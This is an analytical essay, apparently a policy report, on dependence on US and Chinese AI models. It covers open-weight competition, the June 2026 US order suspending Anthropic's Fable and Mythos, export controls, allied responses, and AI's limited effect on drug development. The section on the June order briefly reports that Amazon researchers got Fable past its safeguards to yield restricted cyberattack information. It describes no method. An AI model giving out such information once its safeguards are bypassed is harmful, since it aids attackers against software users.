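In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), the think tank CSIS warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. So far, that alternative has gained much more in use than in revenue. But customers who spend little on Chinese models can depend on them just as much. A hospital that pays almost nothing for a model could still be badly hurt by losing it, unless it has its own copy or can easily find another.

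### Does anyone need the best model?

The Harvard economist Jason Furman thinks having the very best model will matter in only a few fields. In September 2026 he said that AI companies may be like carmakers raising their cars' top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour (Sweet, 2026, *Who'll win AI race?*). Racing drivers would care, but most people would be just as well off with a car that does 100. If so, the companies are competing for an ever smaller group of customers.

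Furman also doubts that any company will dominate AI as Google dominated search. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude. It's also fairly easy to switch between them. He makes exceptions for cybersecurity, military espionage and some cutting-edge research. In security, he says, the second-best model may not be good enough.

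Many companies already use cheaper models where they can. A June 2026 report by the bank UBS, cited in 龙, found that about 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending in some way, often by sending only the hardest tasks to the most expensive models. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

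The best numerical support for Furman comes from Epoch AI's research on prices. According to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question to score 75% on GPQA. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question. Prices fall fastest at first, by about 66% every three months. At that rate, a country that waited four months would pay less than a quarter of the original price for the same score.

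The cost of finished work probably falls more slowly than this. A company also has to pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. Some of today's prices may be low only because investors are covering the losses. Several Chinese companies were reportedly raising their prices in the summer of 2026, and DeepSeek's new prices took effect in August.

*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too. Luna, a closed American model, is a good example. A country looking for cheap AI may therefore still buy it from an American company, but that company won't have much leverage over a customer who could get something similar elsewhere.

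Furman's argument is weakest where it assumes that today's models are already good enough for most people. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If the next model could do that work and competing models couldn't, the difference would matter to ordinary offices. Customers on Vercel also spend nearly all their money on the expensive models, which suggests that customers still value better ones.

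Switching is also harder for a company than for someone using a chatbot. According to the essay on Huxiu, a company may replace its model quite easily but not the software that connects the model to its data and procedures. The House committees say that replacing a model already built into other products can take months. The difficulty of switching helps whoever supplies the software, which need not be the company that built the model or even one in the same country.

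Even in cybersecurity, a model that is months behind the best can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. An attacker only needs a model good enough to find a way in, though a defender may need the best one available.

### What the public gap leaves out

Public tests don't cover unreleased models. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable. A four-month gap between public models could therefore mean a gap of nearly eight months between the best American model in existence and the best open one. The gap between the countries is probably smaller, because Chinese companies have unreleased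 models too. But Epoch AI notes that open models also tend to do worse on private tests, which their makers can't train for.

An unreleased model doesn't directly make other countries dependent, because nobody there is using it. It could still increase the lead if the company that made it used it to build its next model. Epoch AI expects this to become important over the next few years, since companies with more compute can use more of the best AI for research.

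A fixed lag also matters more as progress accelerates, just as a fixed delay in adopting technology leaves a country further behind when growth is faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Most published lags measure the first. Suppose the leader gained ten points in the past six months, and the follower is ten points behind and gains ten points a year. The published lag would be six months, but the follower would need a year to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader would be further ahead.

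Compute could make the two lags diverge in this way. Estimates of the American advantage over China in compute range from about fivefold to 16-fold. The higher figure is an estimate for 2025 published on Huxiu, with a forecast of about 25-fold for 2027. These figures are rough, and the sources count compute differently. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

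### Who decides whether models stay open

A few companies build nearly all of the best open models, and any of them could stop releasing them. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was planning to offer open versions of its next models only "eventually". Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek's success.

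Governments could stop open releases too. CNAS reports that Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "encourage open-source", but also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees signs that Beijing will regulate open models in tiers. According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

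The committees fear that cheap Chinese models will lead to the same kind of dependence as Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set up a $5 billion program to remove. That fear is reasonable for people who use a Chinese company's online service, because the company can cut them off or raise its prices. It applies much less to people who have downloaded a model. A Chinese company can't switch off a copy running on a server in Brazil, and the user doesn't need the company's help to keep it working.

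The user still depends on choices the company made during training. The model may have a political slant or security flaws, and the committees warn that ordinary tests may not find them. Retraining can correct some of these problems, but only if the user knows what to look for. The user also depends on someone to supply the next version. If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, existing copies would keep working but would fall further behind newer models every month.

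How much that hurts depends on who else offers open models. Uganda's developer was able to switch from Qwen to Gemma, but the largest models have fewer alternatives. According to Wallstreetcn, most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones. Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI were the main American companies building their own.

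### The American dispute over open weights

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led many American technology companies to fear that their government would ban or restrict open models. On 24 July they published an open letter opposing this, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By early August it had 235 signatories, including OpenAI, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

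The signatories argued that American leadership depends on many companies using and improving AI rather than on a single frontier model. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a model once they release it and can't easily trace modified copies. But they argued that cyber defenders need capable models too. They also described distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and asked the government to target unlawful copying with narrower rules.

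Anthropic did not sign. In a blog post three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that he also called for mandatory safety tests for open and closed models, and for measures to slow China's AI development.

Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions, though that doesn't make either wrong about the risks. Nvidia sells chips that can run anyone's models, and many of the smaller signatories build products on cheap models. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with those cheap models. By November the House committees were recommending that the United States build a competitive open model of its own, find out where Chinese models are in use, and punish illicit distillation.

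Banning Chinese models in the United States would deprive American companies of a cheap option, but people in Brazil or Uganda could still use their copies. If the US government restricted American open models instead, those countries would have fewer alternatives to Chinese ones.

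## Cutting other countries off from AI

A country has more reason to keep its own copy of an open model if a foreign government could cut it off from the closed ones. In June 2026 the US government cut the whole world off from two of the best American models for 18 days. Those were hosted models, which run on their maker's servers. A government can also withhold chips, cloud computing or updates, and these measures take effect at very different speeds.

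| What a government withholds | How soon the target feels it | What the target still has |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Months or years | The chips it already owns, plus weaker, smuggled or home-made ones |
| Cloud computing | Hours or days | Its own data centres and other countries' cloud companies |
| Hosted models | Hours | Other companies' models and any open models it can run |
| Updates | Months, or sooner if a security flaw needs fixing | The version it already has |

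The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Chinese companies kept the chips they had and bought weaker ones that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, until the US government restricted those too in 2023. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 of these weaker chips. The controls hurt Chinese companies more as models get larger and older chips become outdated. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the controls were a bigger problem for his company than money.

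The export controls also hurt American companies. In April 2025 Washington started requiring licences for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Washington later allowed limited sales of a better chip, the H200. But Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, so it discouraged Chinese developers from buying the H200, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026).

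Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls "a cautionary tale" because Chinese models got closer to the frontier while the controls were in force. But the gap might have narrowed even more without them, and the United States still has several times as much compute as China.

A cloud company can act much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A cloud company could also shut down an AI model running on its servers, even an open one. Microsoft is an American company but was following European sanctions, so the United States isn't the only government that can use this method.

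### The June 2026 order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defence against hackers. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly warned senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to provide restricted information about cyberattacks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes several calls that followed between the administration and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

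At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and others living in the United States. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working.

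The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw Fable, and that the government had acted reluctantly. He said the flaw enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it exposed only a few minor weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all the other models the company later tested, including a small Claude model and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but if those results are right, the order kept little from hackers that they couldn't get from other models.

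The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Officials, however, said no other model on the market had reached Mythos's level. The order may have been about security, Anthropic, or both, so it is an uncertain guide to how Washington would treat other companies.

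### Was it legal?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect immediately. It had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a rule about exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Britain and Canada.

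Using a hosted model may not count as an export under US law. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software did not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's probable reading of the export rules "a considerable stretch", because users see only the model's answers, not its parameters. The rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though people can work out the source code from it. This weakens a reply the government could make, that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers.

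An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, when the models had already been off for 11 days. A government can therefore get most of what it wants from a short cut-off before any court rules on it.

### How the allies responded

The order came just before a summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in Evian, France. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials indicated they were more likely to lift the ban for everyone than for Britain alone.

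Other leaders looked for a more general solution. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes talks with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about giving access to approved countries or companies. Emmanuel Macron of France discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" afterwards.

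The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU then had to negotiate with Washington as well as with Anthropic.

European politicians talked about an American "kill switch". *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the episode further proof that Europe needed its own technology. Yet later that month the EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership. Losing access didn't stop them from joining, but they had been preparing to join before the order, so their decision doesn't show that Washington forced them.

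### Who paid for the ban

The order did little harm to foreign users, because Fable had been available for only three days and they could go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A British member of parliament said that hospitals and researchers had been using Fable, but they can't have come to depend on it in three days. Businesses still had to find every internal tool that used the two models, including any that switched automatically to the newest version, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised.

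The ban hurt Americans too, because American customers lost both models and Anthropic lost sales while it was preparing to list its shares. The company's revenue was nearly $47 billion a year, according to DW, which works out to about $2.3 billion over 18 days. Its lost sales must have been far smaller, because customers could still pay for its older models. The longer-term risk was that investors would worry about the government switching off Anthropic's products again.

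The order also affected research staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks out most of their engineers. That is probably an exaggeration, since the order didn't apply to citizens or permanent residents, wherever they were born. Still, barring even a minority of researchers from the model they are working on would slow a company down.

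The ban also conflicted with Trump's plan to get other countries to build on American AI. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration, said the plan's strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers". Even Sacks, who had defended the original order, warned in late June against moving away from a pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

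### The end of the ban and the new approvals

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos, though it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

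The order won concessions from Anthropic. The company added a filter against the technique that Amazon had reported, and promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. But Washington made no public demand of Britain or France in return for access.

The government then became more involved in deciding who gets new models. On the day of Lutnick's exemption, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the administration's request, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the government picking the customers".

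In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over these decisions through a new programme called Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lists of organisations with early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models now needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Quartz (2026), covering the same report, wrote more cautiously that the administration was "moving to take control". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House declined to publish its framework for vetting new models. A foreign government therefore can't easily tell what would lead to it losing access.

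Delaying a new model's release abroad harms the United States less than withdrawing an old model, because nobody has built anything on the new one yet. But other countries also lose less, and only until a substitute catches up. Open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so holding a model back for a year would give the United States some leverage in the first few months and much less after that.

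### What makes dependence dangerous

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade can give one country power over another. A threat to stop trading, like a threat to cut off AI, is stronger when it comes from the country that would lose less. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's.

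In Hirschman's account, a dependent country is weaker the more it gains from the trade, the longer and more painful it would be to switch to other partners, and the more influence its exporters and importers have at home. A Bulgarian farmer who sells to Germany will urge the Bulgarian government to stay friendly with Germany. Similarly, a European company that has rebuilt its business around an American AI model might oppose European rules that annoy the US government.

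By these measures, the June order gave the United States very little leverage over its allies. They lost a small improvement, they could switch back quickly, and no industry yet depended on Fable. Cutting off every American model would hurt far more, because users would have to turn to Chinese models and existing copies of open ones, which are months behind. If the United States also stopped selling chips, countries with few of their own would struggle to run even those models.

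Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why some countries can cut others off so easily. Many global networks run through a few central points, and a government with legal power over those points can use them to block its opponents (the "chokepoint effect") or to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 after pressure from the United States and the EU.

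The June case fits the chokepoint effect well because one letter to one company cut off access worldwide. But AI models are easier to replace than SWIFT. Banks need SWIFT because other banks use it, so a rival network with only a few members is nearly useless. A hospital can switch to a different model whether or not anyone else does. Chip supply is closer to a true chokepoint because few companies can make advanced chips.

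The panopticon effect could matter even if nobody is cut off. A company that hosts a model can see what foreign ministries and businesses ask the model. Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. The US government could try to obtain such data through its courts. Running an open model on one's own computers avoids this risk.

The order also took the model away from American customers, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. If companies start checking their users' nationality, the government could repeat the ban without cutting off Americans. That would make the threat of a ban more credible, although companies would still lose foreign sales.

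### Do countries without frontier AI lose bargaining power?

Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that countries without frontier AI will lose bargaining power. Germany, for example, sells machinery and engineering to the United States and buys AI from it. If American AI could do much of that engineering, the United States would need Germany less, and Germany would need American AI more. The imbalance Hirschman described would then grow, even if both countries became richer.

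In June Leicht told Axios (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026) that Chinese models, especially open ones, would be "an attractive back-up" for some uses. But he thought no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration hesitate. He is probably right that China couldn't quickly replace all American AI. The administration did end the ban after 18 days, but the pressure came at least as much from American companies and Trump's supporters as from the prospect of losing customers to China.

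Some countries can threaten to withhold something in return. China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in magnets, motors and electronics. In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Shortages soon followed, and Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week. China announced much broader controls in October, Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and by early November the two governments had agreed to suspend several of their newest measures for a year. China had shown that it could hurt the United States within weeks, faster than American chip controls hurt China.

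The Netherlands also has a chokepoint in ASML's chip-making machines. But the company's main customers are chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a Dutch export ban would hurt several friendly countries. Machines already in use would keep running until they needed parts or repairs. ASML also depends on American components. Washington has so far used this chokepoint more than the Dutch have, and under American pressure the Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

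Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Cutting the United States off from these chips would do enormous damage, but Taiwan relies on American weapons and support to deter China, so its government could hardly threaten to do it. TSMC has also promised to invest $165 billion in the United States, which will reduce American dependence on its factories in Taiwan.

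Leicht's argument is therefore much weaker for China than for most other countries. The EU might have real bargaining power if its members acted together and treated ASML as a shared asset. Countries such as Rwanda have nothing comparable to withhold and would have to rely on having several suppliers to choose from.

### Building a substitute

Dependent countries can also try to escape their dependence. In a 1978 essay, Hirschman criticised his own earlier book for overlooking this. He argued that a small country has strong reasons to concentrate on ending its dependence, while the large country has many other concerns.

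Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, to avoid depending on GPS, which the American military runs. Until 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. EU governments approved Galileo in 2002, even though the Pentagon had urged them not to. Its first services began in December 2016, and the EU set aside about €7 billion for it and a related system for 2014–20 alone. Most new phones can now use both GPS and Galileo, so the United States can no longer deny Europeans satellite navigation by switching off GPS.

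Galileo took 14 years to build but still succeeded, because finding one's position hardly changed as a task in that time. An AI model that took 14 years to build would be out of date by the time it was finished. But a country that wants AI can start with an open model today, whereas Europe had no alternative to GPS until it built its own satellites.

A shared system can also create a new dependence. When Britain left the EU, it lost access to the secure government service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system. It considered building its own system but dropped the plan in 2020. A European AI model would raise the same problem for any country outside the group that controls it.

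Graylin and Rosenwasser see the first signs of an escape from American AI in the days after the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. But training a model and preparing it for release takes more than a day or two, so both projects must have started before the order. The order may have affected the timing and advertising of the releases, and it certainly gave customers a reason to pay attention to them.

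Governments had also begun spending before June. Canada committed C$2 billion to AI computing capacity in 2024, and Britain announced up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Planned data centres still have to be built, and governments disagree about how much they are willing to spend.

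This isn't nearly enough to match the American frontier. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. At mid-2026 exchange rates, the EU's €20 billion is little more than 3% of that, and the EU will spend it over several years.

Running a good open model could be enough to get a country through an emergency if it were cut off from foreign AI. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 fits on about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, so 100,000 chips with similar memory could hold more than 5,000 copies, each serving many users at once. Hospitals and ministries would still need software that could switch to the open model, and staff who had practised making the switch.

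But the gigafactories will probably need American-designed chips. The United States could refuse to sell them, though it would find it much harder to stop chips already installed in Europe from working. The gigafactories would therefore protect Europe fairly well against losing access to American models, but against a chip ban only until the installed chips became too old or too few.

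## Drug development: from finding a molecule to supplying a medicine

A country whose AI lead gave it the only effective treatment for a disease would have far more leverage than Washington had over its allies in June 2026, because patients may have no alternative to a medicine, as hospitals usually do to an AI model. But AI mostly helps with the early stages of making a medicine, and many countries share the rest of the work.

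Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that they think plays a part in a disease. They design a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in animals. The drug then goes through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarises how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes them. Phase 1 checks safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 tests it more thoroughly in 300 to 3,000.

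| Stage | What AI speeds up | Who holds the capacity | Could an AI leader shut others out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Searching genetic data and research papers | Universities and companies in many countries | Hardly, since much of the data is public |
| Molecule | Designing and ranking candidates | AI and drug companies, mainly in the US, Europe and China | For a while, if the best tools stay private |
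| Animal tests | Weeding out toxic molecules beforehand | Laboratories and animal breeders | No |
| Phases 1 to 3 | Finding patients, paperwork, analysis | Hospitals and their patients | No |
| Approval | Writing and checking applications | Each country's regulator | Only from its own market |
| Patent | Finding molecules to claim | Patent owners, under each country's law | Yes, until the patent expires or a government overrides it |
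| Manufacture | Planning the chemistry | Factories, many of them in China and India | Only if it also controls the factories |

Some of these stages have chokepoints that have nothing to do with AI. For example, China supplied about 60% of the monkeys that American laboratories imported in 2019. It stopped exporting them in early 2020, and American researchers ran short.

### How much time AI can save

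Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five for discovery and seven for everything after it. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, discovery takes six months and the total falls to 7.5 years. Even instant discovery would leave seven years.

A lead in AI shrinks in the same way. If a rival's AI makes discovery only five times as fast, the rival needs one year for discovery and eight years in total. The leader's AI speeds up discovery twice as much, but the leader's drug arrives just six months earlier. Those months could still be valuable, because the first company to file usually gets the patent.

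Trials may take up an even larger share of the total. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. If discovery takes five years before that, the same tenfold speed-up in discovery would cut the total from 15.5 years to 11.

The best-documented real case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. About half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026), a drug developer listed in Hong Kong, used one AI system to choose the target and another to design the molecule. The company says it usually finds a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years using traditional methods.

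*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico identified rentosertib's target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, almost 11 years later. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that once a company has a candidate, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Insilico Medicine announced the first dose of the Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, without patients or doctors knowing who gets which. The company expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028 and to have initial results in December 2029. On that schedule, finding the patients would take about 26 months, more than twice as long as treating each one. The trial has 47 centres, all in China, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026),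 so each centre has to find an average of one patient about every four months. AI could help search medical records for suitable people, but it can't give a country the advantage of having big hospitals and many patients.

The drug may also fail. In the earlier Phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but only 18 patients received the highest dose and 17 the placebo, according to AJMC.

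Testing is becoming a bottleneck in other sciences too. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own estimates. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI but has little reason to exaggerate the bottleneck.

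*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares drug development to seven lanes of traffic feeding a single toll booth. On this view, finding drug candidates faster would not get them through development sooner, because they would still wait at the same bottleneck. More candidates could even lengthen the wait, unless AI can also identify which ones are worth testing.

### Do AI-found drugs succeed more often?

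Most drugs that enter trials fail, so AI could matter much more if it picked better ones. By the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass Phase 1, 33% of those pass Phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass Phase 3. The table shows what would happen to 100 drugs if AI improved one of these rates. It uses the midpoint, 27.5%, for Phase 3.

| | Pass Phase 1 | Pass Phase 2 | Pass Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
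| FDA's rates | 70 | 23 | 6 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% | 85 | 28 | 8 |
| Phase 2 success doubles to 66% | 70 | 46 | 13 |

So far, AI seems to have helped mainly with Phase 1 trials. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a 2024 analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (about 88%) succeeded in Phase 1, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2 the AI molecules' success rate was only about 40%. The analysis came from Boston Consulting Group, which called the overall effect "positive but modest", according to ProMarket.

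*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a sensible explanation for the difference. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body handles it, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on both counts. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that the researchers may have misunderstood. The Phase 1 result may also overstate AI's ability. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI projects deal with established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

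Boston Consulting Group thought a 40% success rate was about normal for Phase 2, but the data company PitchBook puts the industry average at 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. PitchBook also notes that AI companies had completed only ten trials. If the 40% comes from those trials, AI companies had four successes, compared with about three at the industry average. A company with a 29% success rate would have four or more successes in ten trials about a third of the time by luck.

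More recent evidence hasn't settled the matter. IQVIA (2026), which supplies data to the drug industry, found in May that AI-enabled drugs did about as well as others in Phase 2. That is mildly good news, because if AI were just getting weak drugs through Phase 1, more of them should have failed in Phase 2. But too few AI-enabled drugs had finished Phase 3 to analyse, and success rates across the industry hadn't changed.

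Bigger samples will take years. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1 but only eight Phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). The same survey lists several failures, including BenevolentAI's eczema drug, which was safe but didn't relieve itching or inflammation, and a cancer drug that Schrödinger stopped after two patients died from the treatment.

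As of October 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest may be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, with a decision due in early 2027. But IntuitionLabs points out that its American designers relied on physics-based simulation and worked on a target that Bristol Myers Squibb had already proved with its own drug, Sotyktu. In June, zasocitinib beat Sotyktu in a direct comparison (Chu (2026), *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). Whether or not zasocitinib counts as an AI drug, it shows how computers can help a latecomer design a better molecule for a target that another company took the risk of proving.

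There is still good reason to think prediction could improve. Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence supported their target. Better AI for finding such evidence could plausibly double the success rate in Phase 2. If only one country had that AI, its companies could get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials.

This is the most plausible way for an AI lead to become a lead in medicines. But trials of the extra medicines would take most of a decade, giving other countries time to copy the AI. Those countries also have their own useful data. UK Biobank, for instance, holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 people and accepts applications from researchers around the world.

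### How quickly others matched AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, in May 2024. Both companies are based in London but belong to Alphabet, Google's American parent. At first, outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website that limited daily predictions, banned commercial use and didn't accept most drug-like molecules.

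| Date | Model | Developer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, UK | Website only, non-commercial |
| August 2024 | HelixFold3 | Baidu, China | Download, non-commercial |
| September 2024 | Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, US | Download, non-commercial at first |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, UK | Code for download, parameters for academics on request |
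| November 2024 | Boltz-1 | MIT, US | Download, any use |
| January 2025 | Protenix | ByteDance, China | Download |
| June 2025 | Boltz-2 | MIT and Recursion, US | Download, any use |

PoseBusters tests whether a model puts a small molecule in the right place on a protein. Chai Discovery reported that Chai-1 scored 77%, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Researchers could therefore download a model of similar accuracy four months after AlphaFold 3 came out, and drug companies could use one freely after six months. Open-weight language models usually lag by a similar amount of time.

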